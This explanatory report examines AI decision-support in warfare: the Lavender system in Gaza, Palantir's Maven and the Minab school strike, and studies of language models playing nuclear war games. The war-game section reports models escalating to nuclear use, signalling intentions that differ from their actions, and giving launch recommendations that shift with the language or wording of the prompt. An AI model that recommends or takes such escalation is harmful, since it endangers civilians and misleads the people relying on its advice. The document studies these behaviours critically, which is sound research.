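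The IDF says critics mistake a limit on an officer's authority for permission to kill. It says officers still had to judge whether the expected harm from a strike below the threshold was excessive, and had to refer any strike above it to a superior. The Cipher Brief defends such thresholds as a precaution because they give the most dangerous decisions to more experienced commanders. That is a reasonable defence of having a threshold, but it also implies that raising the threshold removes a precaution from every strike that no longer needs a senior officer's approval. It is not known how often officers refused strikes below the threshold.

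Interviewees in *NAZA* mention approvals for strikes expected to kill 200 and even 500 civilians. Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’* reports that the military denies ever planning or carrying out a strike expected to kill close to 500. The military also says that no threshold of 200 ever existed and that the real ones were "much lower", but it did not reveal them, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026).

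Errors may cause only a minority of the civilian deaths in such strikes. Suppose that each of 100 strikes kills the listed person and ten civilian bystanders, and that 10 of the listed people are civilians. The strikes then kill 1,010 civilians. A perfect list would prevent the 10 mistaken strikes and save 110 of these civilians, but the other 900 would still die, and the harm model doesn't include them.

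The decision to attack junior members at home therefore probably mattered more than Lavender's error rate. An official who had worked on earlier Israeli operations told the Guardian that the IDF had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members. Abraham's sources say it did so in this war because suspects were easier to find at home, usually at night with their families. People chose that policy, and software that could track thousands of phones made it practical. Bombing homes probably raised s, the average harm from an uncaught error, because a wrongly listed man's family would be there too.

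Tracking a phone can also lead to a strike on a house where the target isn't present. One soldier in *NAZA* recalls an attack aimed at a man who had gone out and left his phone behind. According to the soldier, the attack killed the man's two young daughters.

The estimates of civilian deaths were also unreliable, because staff sometimes based them on the share of people who had left a neighbourhood. If a house normally holds ten people and 80% of the district has left, the estimate is two people inside, although the family may have stayed and taken in ten relatives. The IDF calls the criticism of this practice partial and flawed. It concedes that in some phases of the war officers lacked the time or resources for certain better checks, but maintains that this broke no law, because the law requires only what is feasible.

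IDF officials estimate that two to three civilians died for every fighter, according to The Times of Israel. That ratio would mean roughly 50,000 civilians were among the 73,000 dead reported by Gaza's Health Ministry. Nobody has published how many died in strikes that began with a recommendation from either system.

The IDF argues that the law does not limit the number or pace of lawful strikes. Ben Daniel agrees that the law examines attacks one at a time but sees this as the problem, and Shereshevsky shares that worry.

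### The case for precision and better records

The IDF told the Washington Post, in an article that the NZ Herald carried, that "if anything, these tools have minimised collateral damage". The tools could plausibly do this by showing an analyst all the intelligence about an address at once. The analyst may then notice that the suspect moved out last month or that displaced families have moved in. In The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, Sarit Zehavi, a reserve officer who helped develop the IDF's method for estimating civilian harm, says that staff were meant to use the estimate to choose a different weapon, issue a warning or cancel the strike. Lauren Spink of CIVIC told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help militaries improve their record.

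RUSI accepts that such software could in theory make analysts much more accurate, but says investigative reporting has cast doubt on whether analysts had time to use it that way in Gaza. To test the IDF's claim, we would need to compare similar strikes made with and without the tools, and the IDF has not published such a comparison.

Software can also leave a better record of a decision than a hurried conversation between officers does. It could store the score, the intelligence behind it, the time each reviewer spent and the number of civilians they expected the strike to kill. Emily Tripp, director of the civilian-casualty monitor Airwars, told Arab News that pre-strike estimates show what a military knew about civilians present, but that militaries rarely release them. If the IDF kept such logs, an independent investigator could use them to check the claim of 20-second reviews and count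 how often officers rejected a recommendation.

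## The Maven system and the strike on a school in Minab

The Maven Smart System is the US military's platform for combining intelligence and planning strikes. The software company Palantir builds it, and American forces relied on it when they attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That day they also destroyed an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon investigated but had not published its findings by late October. Much of what we know about the software's role comes from unnamed officials, as with Lavender in Gaza.

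### From drone video to targeting platform

A Pentagon team began Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage from the Middle East. The team used *computer vision*, software that recognizes objects in images, to pick out possible militant hideouts (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and Palantir replaced it (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars).

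The name Maven now covers two things that can fail in different ways. The first is a set of algorithms that label objects such as vehicles and buildings in images, and these might mistake a truck for a rocket launcher. The second is the Maven Smart System, the platform on which staff see those labels alongside other intelligence and plan an attack. It might correctly display a record that is ten years out of date.

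### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

The algorithms reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars had been tracking alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the counts, from which the deaths per strike and the changes follow by division:

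| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | × 1.4 or more |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, though the average strike also became deadlier. Maven could have contributed to both, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks. But the rules also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the requirement that strikes there have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on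 private contractors.

Any of these changes could have raised the numbers without Maven. To separate their effects from Maven's, a researcher would need to know which strikes used Maven, or find a similar campaign where the rules changed but Maven wasn't used. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes it nearly impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. The counts are also minimums, so fuller local reporting after 2017 could explain part of the increase.

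Shabibi claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, though The Intercept's headline for the same analysis, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, could easily lead readers to conclude that Maven was responsible. Shabibi's claim is a fair reply to Palantir, whose spokesperson called the technology critical to protecting civilians. But the figures can't rule out a benefit, because deaths might well have risen under the looser rules even if Maven had prevented some mistakes.

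An attack in Syria is better evidence of how the software can add to harm. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Shabibi describes them as labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected Barakat's claim. If Barakat is right, the software correctly found a vehicle and people misjudged who was in it, but they might never have attacked it without the detection.

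### How the platform works now

The Maven system that Central Command used against Iran combines over 150 kinds of data, including radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications, on a single display. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders would otherwise have to consult eight or nine separate systems.

Staff can ask Maven for targets of a certain type, such as missile batteries, and the software ranks them by strategic importance. Once they choose a target, it identifies the unit in the best position to attack and proposes a direction of approach and a weapon. Officers are supposed to review every target before a commander orders the strike. Afterwards, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

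Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, became part of Maven in late 2024. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic after a dispute over the model's military uses. Journalists disagree about what Claude does. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it scans and summarizes documents, and that language models are far from able to make targeting decisions. Military Times reports that it also helps rank targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If that is right, a military lawyer could receive a recommendation and an argument for its legality that both rest on the same faulty record.

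Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then led the intelligence agency that had adopted Project Maven, said in 2025 that the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. He also said that 20 people using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Neither figure measures how many of the decisions were correct.

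The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in poor conditions such as bad weather. Military Times was still repeating these figures in March 2026, which suggests that the Pentagon had not released a newer comparison, but they are a poor guide to software that has had two more years of development. They also have little bearing on Minab, because an algorithm could recognize every building in an image without detecting that the navy had moved out of one of them.

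### More than 13,000 targets

The United States struck over 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited by Military Times. Officials later gave Bloomberg the same figure. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That is about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and an average of about 320 a day afterwards.

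The number of targets that came from Maven is less clear. The Decoder says that Claude, within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day, while Military Times says the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates. Central Command had also built up lists of Iranian targets over decades, according to Albergotti's sources. So the military had to choose among existing targets and check that they were still valid, rather than discover 1,000 in a day. Much of the haste was in that choosing and checking.

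The strikes did not produce the quick victory that the administration repeatedly declared. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months later. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven can help a commander strike more targets, but those strikes may not win the war.

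### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside the same compound. By 2016 a barrier separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A 2018 image shows the school with painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

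An American intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and government auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. According to The Decoder, people reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

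The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old images. Their age can't be the whole explanation, because they would date from about 2019, when the barrier and the playground were already there. Albergotti's sources call the changes subtle, and reviewers without an older picture for comparison might have missed them. But officials told Bloomberg there was clear evidence that the site's purpose had changed.

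Three sources told CNN that messages in the databases had also warned senior commanders more generally that the intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date, and that the commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency", Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Analysts had not been able to update everything before the war began.

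Much of the time pressure came from Washington. The fullest account, a Bloomberg report that the Los Angeles Times carried in September 2026 as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, draws on officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation. They said the administration demanded an overwhelming assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which left less time to settle the target list. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority. The Minab site was still classified as a Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare such lists and work out how each target served the operation's aims, but with Maven much of that work took minutes.

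Several checks could still have caught the mistake. Reviewers normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something seems odd they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. Nobody has confirmed that anyone did so for Minab. Target vetting is optional under US doctrine, and it is unclear whether Central Command requested it, but a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a new campaign.

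A third check had become routine since the Kabul drone strike of 2021. The Pentagon had built up teams to map where civilians live and work near a target, estimate who would be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Hegseth dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut the teams' staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team from ten people to one.

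None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. They did not know whether a review would have raised doubts, but looking for schools near a target is part of mapping where civilians are. Even without the cuts, the team would have been too small, since ten people would have had 100 targets each for the first day alone.

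### How many people died

Bloomberg mentions two Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* mentions three. Between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

Specific counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. The lowest comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Just Security gives at least 165 children, teachers and parents, and Military Times gives at least 168 people, citing UN and Iranian officials. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that Iranian authorities told the New York Times at least 175 people had died. Iranian state media reported the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults. Since 168 appears both as a total and as a count of children alone, someone may have confused the two. Bloomberg gives a lower figure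 of at least 123 children. Human Rights Watch matched some names on lists of the dead with those on body bags and caskets, which independently supports part of the Iranian count.

### An investigation that stayed secret

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of the usual damage assessment, and these pointed to an American strike. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally examines all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July. A US official replied that a separate investigation by a general outside Central Command was meant to replace it.

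That general submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress, but Central Command has held onto it. Only a handful of officers could see what the people involved in the strike had told investigators, even though American forces were still bombing Iran and could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes. One source told Cohen that "the Pentagon was in damage control". A year earlier, the Defense Intelligence Agency had assessed that American strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear facilities, contradicting Trump, and its director later lost his job. Other officers may have concluded that a candid damage assessment would hurt their careers.

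In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Its finding is not binding. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. In July Trump said he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

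### People, process or software

The earliest detailed explanation was human error. Former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti in March that intelligence staff had misread satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. Officials told the New York Times much the same, and said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

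The later reporting supports their account of how the error began. People classified the site, and the entry was wrong long before anyone put it into Maven. Albergotti's sources also said the military mainly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones like a naval base. But their account mostly covers how the target list came to be wrong. It doesn't explain why nobody corrected the entry in the final days, when Maven was at the centre of the work.

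Crootof blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets. She thinks the strike was just the kind of mistake that the civilian-protection programme existed to prevent, and points out that the programme's 2022 plan included instructions to use AI tools to lower the risk. She also argues that simply adding a person to approve the machine's output would not solve the problem, because people defer to machines and misread their displays.

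Crootof also explains why the military has little legal incentive to improve. If nobody acted wilfully, nobody is criminally liable, and victims of an accident have no right to compensation. She agrees that criminal law should require intent, but wants a separate way to compensate civilians and hold militaries accountable for accidents. The UN mission judged this strike to be worse than an accident, though it could not see the Pentagon's report.

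Bloomberg's sources agree with much of this, but they also said some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven. The sources could not explain why these staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. If the staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound, they made an error of omission, which the aircraft-identification surveys could not measure.

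Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said there was no evidence that it was, and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for data quality. They added that users' understanding of what such tools do often comes to differ from what the contract says.

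The denial and the investigators' account could both be true. Maven may have done everything Palantir had promised while officers relied on it for a check that nobody had built. From Palantir's point of view, the customer misunderstood the product. But a military that plans mainly around one system should find out what its staff think the system checks, and a developer can display a record's age next to the target. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The addition suggests that the check staff had expected was feasible, though it doesn't show that the company was to blame.

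Bloomberg's account fits less easily with CNN's. If senior commanders approved the strikes knowing that the records were badly out of date, their decision would look more like ordinary haste than automation bias. Perhaps junior staff trusted Maven while their superiors set aside the warnings. We would need the unpublished report to know.

### What nobody has established about AI's role

No public evidence shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point, and David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg's sources say that Maven recommended the site, but not how much its ranking mattered, whether Claude processed the record, or how long anyone looked at the target before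 approving it.

We also don't know whether the attack would have happened without Maven. The Guard's navy was such a high priority that a smaller, slower campaign might still have included the compound, with the same wrong entry. Maven probably did not cause this particular error. If it made things worse, it more likely did so by weakening the checks. A list that took minutes to prepare gave staff less chance to notice a problem, and some of them thought the software was checking for problems. Maven may also have allowed a much larger first wave, which left less time for each target, but a commander who wanted 1,000 strikes on the first day might have rushed the staff even without it.

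The military may not have the records to settle this. In February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a Central Command official said Maven's algorithms had helped find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played a part in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had described.

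### Could an automated check have caught the school?

Some targeting experts hope that better-connected databases and more AI will prevent such mistakes. The Decoder reports that software could compare each target with a public service such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because even a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

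For Minab this is plausible, given how openly the school operated. Even without AI, an ordinary link between the analyst's 2019 note and the target database might have shown the warning to the people choosing targets, just as a simple comparison of coordinates could have stopped the attack on the hospital in Kunduz. But we are judging in hindsight, when we already know what the tool needed to find. The person who told Bloomberg that Palantir's new function had caught some anomalies did not say how many it had missed or how many of its warnings were false.

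An example with invented numbers shows what such a check could offer. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are really civilian sites. The software flags 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian sites | 16 | 4 |
| Military targets | 98 | 882 |

Analysts would have 114 flagged targets to examine. At half an hour each, that is 57 hours of work, or about six people for a ten-hour shift. Giving all 1,000 targets the same attention would take 50 people. So a fairly crude check and a few analysts could prevent most of the mistakes, provided that the analysts recognize the real civilian sites when they look. The software would still miss four civilian sites, and reviewers might examine those less carefully because it had not flagged them.

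Only about one flag in seven would be correct, so hurried commanders would be tempted to ignore them. Before Minab, commanders reportedly went ahead despite a warning. That warning covered the database in general, and a notice that records are old is easier to dismiss than a message that there seems to be a school at these coordinates. Even so, a specific warning only helps if someone is willing to delay the strike. The Pentagon could require that a flagged target stay off the list until a named officer has examined the evidence and cleared it. In this example, that would have meant holding back 114 strikes on the first day of the war, most of them on real military targets, while the White House was demanding an overwhelming attack.

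## War games played by language models

At Minab, software helped staff choose targets after political leaders had decided to attack. A language model could also advise leaders earlier, when they are deciding whether to answer an incident with a protest, a blockade or a missile. Researchers test what models might recommend by having them play war games, in which each model acts for a country in an invented crisis. The results made headlines because the models often turned to nuclear weapons. But the same model could avoid almost all violence in one game and launch nuclear weapons nearly every time in another, and researchers disagree about why.

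### Kahn's ladder and how to score a move

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, pictured escalation as a ladder. His book *On Escalation* (1965) described 44 rungs, from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. A *firebreak* is a boundary on this ladder that both sides recognize and hesitate to cross, such as the one between conventional and nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, shortened the ladder to 30 options for a game between language models. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, gave each option a number. These are some of them:

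| Value | Option | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete Surrender | Withdraws and pays reparations |
| 0 | Return to Start Line | Moves all forces back to where they were before the crisis |
| 100 | Maximum Conventional Effort | Wages all-out conventional war |
| 125 | Nuclear Signaling | Announces that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | Hits a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
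| 725 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign | Makes several tactical strikes and threatens worse |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Targets major cities and demands surrender |
| 1,000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Attacks the capital and population centres |

The models saw only the descriptions, so they had to infer from the wording which moves were more dangerous. Designers choose the numbers, and their choice affects any study that reports an average. In an earlier game by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, a peace offer scored −2 and a nuclear attack 60, so thirty peace offers would cancel out one nuclear attack.

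### The first results

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the war game that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. Copies of a single model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. Each day they chose from 27 actions. The researchers ran the game with five models: GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in when the models escalated.

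GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only model tested that had not gone through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more answers like those rated highly. This suggests that such training restrains models, but a single model without it is weak evidence.

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave national security experts a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, and compared their responses with those of language models simulating teams in the same crisis. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, summarize the study as showing that the models' answers can be more aggressive than the experts' and can shift when the scenario changes. Payne goes further and calls the models significantly more aggressive.

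### A tournament between three models

Payne's own study, from February 2026, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had far more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

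A turn has three phases. In the *reflection* phase, the model assesses the situation, including how far it can believe its opponent. In the *forecast* phase, it predicts the opponent's next move. In the *decision* phase, it chooses a signal (the intention it announces) and an action, which may differ from the signal. The program passes the text from each phase to the next, so the model writes its reasoning before it chooses. This order doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the choice.

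Both sides move at the same time, so each has to guess what the other will do. The side with the higher-numbered move gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a lead of five points wins outright. Nuclear moves wear down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths do not affect the score. So a player who backs down while the other presses on loses territory and gets nothing in return.

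Payne also added accidents. Any move at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of rising by one to three rungs, and only the side that made the move learned that the rise was unintended. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

### What the 95% figure counts

The study became known for a figure of 95%, which some reports give as the share of games with nuclear threats and others as the share with nuclear use. In the paper, both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in the same number of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure for signalling in its headline and for nuclear use in a quotation from Payne.

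The second figure may be a little too high. Payne counts every move at 450 or above as tactical use, but the moves at 850 and 950 are threats. He mentions three threats of a strategic strike that did not have their full effect on territory. Under his rules, this means that nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon in that game when the threat was made.

Counting games rather than moves also makes nuclear use look more constant than it was. An appendix lists 28 moves at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. The players made at most 42 moves on final turns, so even if all of those were at 450 or above, the total would be 70 out of 658 moves, or about 11%. Long games give players many chances to use a nuclear weapon, so a player with a 2% chance of using one on each turn would have a 33% chance of doing so at least once in 20 turns.

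All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions said the enemy was about to strike first. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe move.

No model, even when losing badly, chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest move any model made was to return to the start line, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. A player that advances and then moves all its forces back has given something up, so Payne's conclusion that the models never accommodated an opponent is slightly too strong. Threats also rarely made the opponent back down. After a nuclear-level move, the other side de-escalated on the next turn only a quarter of the time.

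### One turn, step by step

In one scenario, each side learns that the other plans to overthrow its government. The game ends after turn 20, and the side with more territory wins. At turn 19, GPT-5.2 was behind Gemini.

GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was losing on the only measure that counted and that it expected Gemini to expand its nuclear attacks. It both signalled and chose rung 725, several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as controlled and strictly limited to military targets. An accident then moved the action up three rungs, the most the rules allow, to 1,000.

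Gemini could not see the signal in time. It forecast a move of 100, all-out conventional war, because GPT-5.2 had a record of signalling higher moves than it played. On turn 18, for example, GPT-5.2 had signalled 350 and played 80. The strike ended the game, and Payne describes Gemini as annihilated.

Payne thinks GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint. The numbers can be explained without that, since this time it did exactly what it had announced until the accident intervened. Gemini's mistake is clearer. Harold Brown feared that officers who had seen too many false alarms would make the same one. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's habit of making empty threats might hide a real strike, but it still forecast only a threat.

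### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one.

There were few games, and if deadlines made no difference, chance would still produce a split this lopsided, in either direction, about 6% of the time for each model. The two results also aren't independent, because three of GPT-5.2's wins were Claude's losses. The change in how GPT-5.2 played is more persuasive than its wins. The median of its highest moves was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

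The deadline may not be the cause, however, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming instructions. One said that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and another said that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, which would require running the same scenario with and without a time limit.

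### Three explanations for escalation

Payne looks for the cause mainly in the models. His best evidence comes from a scenario in which allies watch to see whether a leader backs down. When Claude played Gemini, they reached 850 within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself under the same rules, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went above 125, so the difference came from the models.

Payne suspects that human feedback in training taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation unless defeat looked certain. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) almost reverses this hypothesis, presenting it as a claim that such training makes models inclined to escalate. Payne's version fits Rivera's result better, but only OpenAI knows how it trained GPT-5.2.

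Panda and Reddie themselves attribute the results to the text that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing their threats. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. Training text drawn from the public record would therefore contain far more about making threats than about backing down.

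In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, attribute escalation to the design of the war game. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They staged nuclear demonstrations but did not go to war. The analysts then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

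League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not say which model they used. They admit that they can't tell whether their first two games differed from Payne's because of the assigned goal or the free choice of moves. Still, they changed only the goal before the third game.

A November 2025 game described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) supports the same conclusion. ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés in a crisis near Svalbard. Its instructions included a penalty for escalation. It applied steady pressure with coast guard ships, an oil export ban and staged video, but never made a direct nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it more measured than the real Kremlin.

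None of these explanations works alone. The game can't be the whole cause, because GPT-5.2 escalated so little against itself under the same rules that Claude and Gemini were playing by when they reached 850. One sentence about Red's goal also made too much difference for the model to be the whole cause. The training text can't easily explain either contrast, but it may explain what a model does once it has been told to win. League and Dawson saw this in some Napoleonic war games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever was happening in the game. The model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to the situation.

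### The same model in different games

Three research groups ran war games in which GPT-5.2 could use nuclear weapons, so comparing their results can show how the set-up affects the same model's behavior.

Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and varied which country was asking for advice. In the escalation scenarios, the model recommended one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. The share of escalation answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. The share that recommended using it was below 2%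 for every model.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found close to the opposite. Nine models each advised a country called Alpha on the last move of a ten-round game. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, its opponent could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. The instructions also said that Alpha's leaders expected to win. Five of the models usually recommended launching, even when Alpha was already certain to win without it.

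| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long game, no deadline | Moved to 450 or above in 17% of games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | Moved to 450 or above in every game |
| Touchent | Last move, told to win, no retaliation | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, five options, no way to win | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

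The rows are not fully comparable, because a whole game offers many more chances than a single answer. But the last two rows both come from single answers, so the gap between them shows that the set-up greatly affects this model's results.

Claude's restraint also varied between war games. In Payne's tournament, Claude Sonnet 4 often threatened cities but never attacked them, which Payne describes as a bright line. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in tests by Jensen and colleagues. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 97% of Touchent's English runs in which Alpha was about to lose. The later version may have lost this restraint, but more likely it was never a firm rule and depended on the risk of retaliation.

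It is also hard to tell whether newer models are more restrained. The 2026 studies tested several generations, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but each used a different game. None ran the same game on successive versions of a model, which would be needed to find a trend. Developers replace their models within months, so a finding about GPT-5.2 may not apply to the model an army uses a year later.

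### Asking in Japanese

Touchent's main experiment changed only the language of the instructions. When Alpha and Beta were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When Alpha was far ahead, it launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was ahead. Models that almost always launched in English did so in Japanese too.

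A second experiment separated the language of the question from the language of the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 again advised an Alpha that was far ahead:

| Instructions in | Told to reason in | Launched |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 93% |
| Japanese | English | 80% |
| English | Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 7% |

Reasoning in Japanese made most of the difference. The instructions never mentioned civilians or morality, but the model's reasoning in Japanese often included the moral consequences of a launch. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. This somewhat supports Panda and Reddie, since a different language probably leads the model to draw on different text.

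Relying on Japanese to make the models safer would be a mistake. When Alpha was far ahead, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53% of the English runs and all of the French ones. Telling Claude to write its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, although the instruction had nothing to do with war. A government should not trust an adviser whose recommendation on nuclear war depends on such details.

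### An experiment to separate the causes

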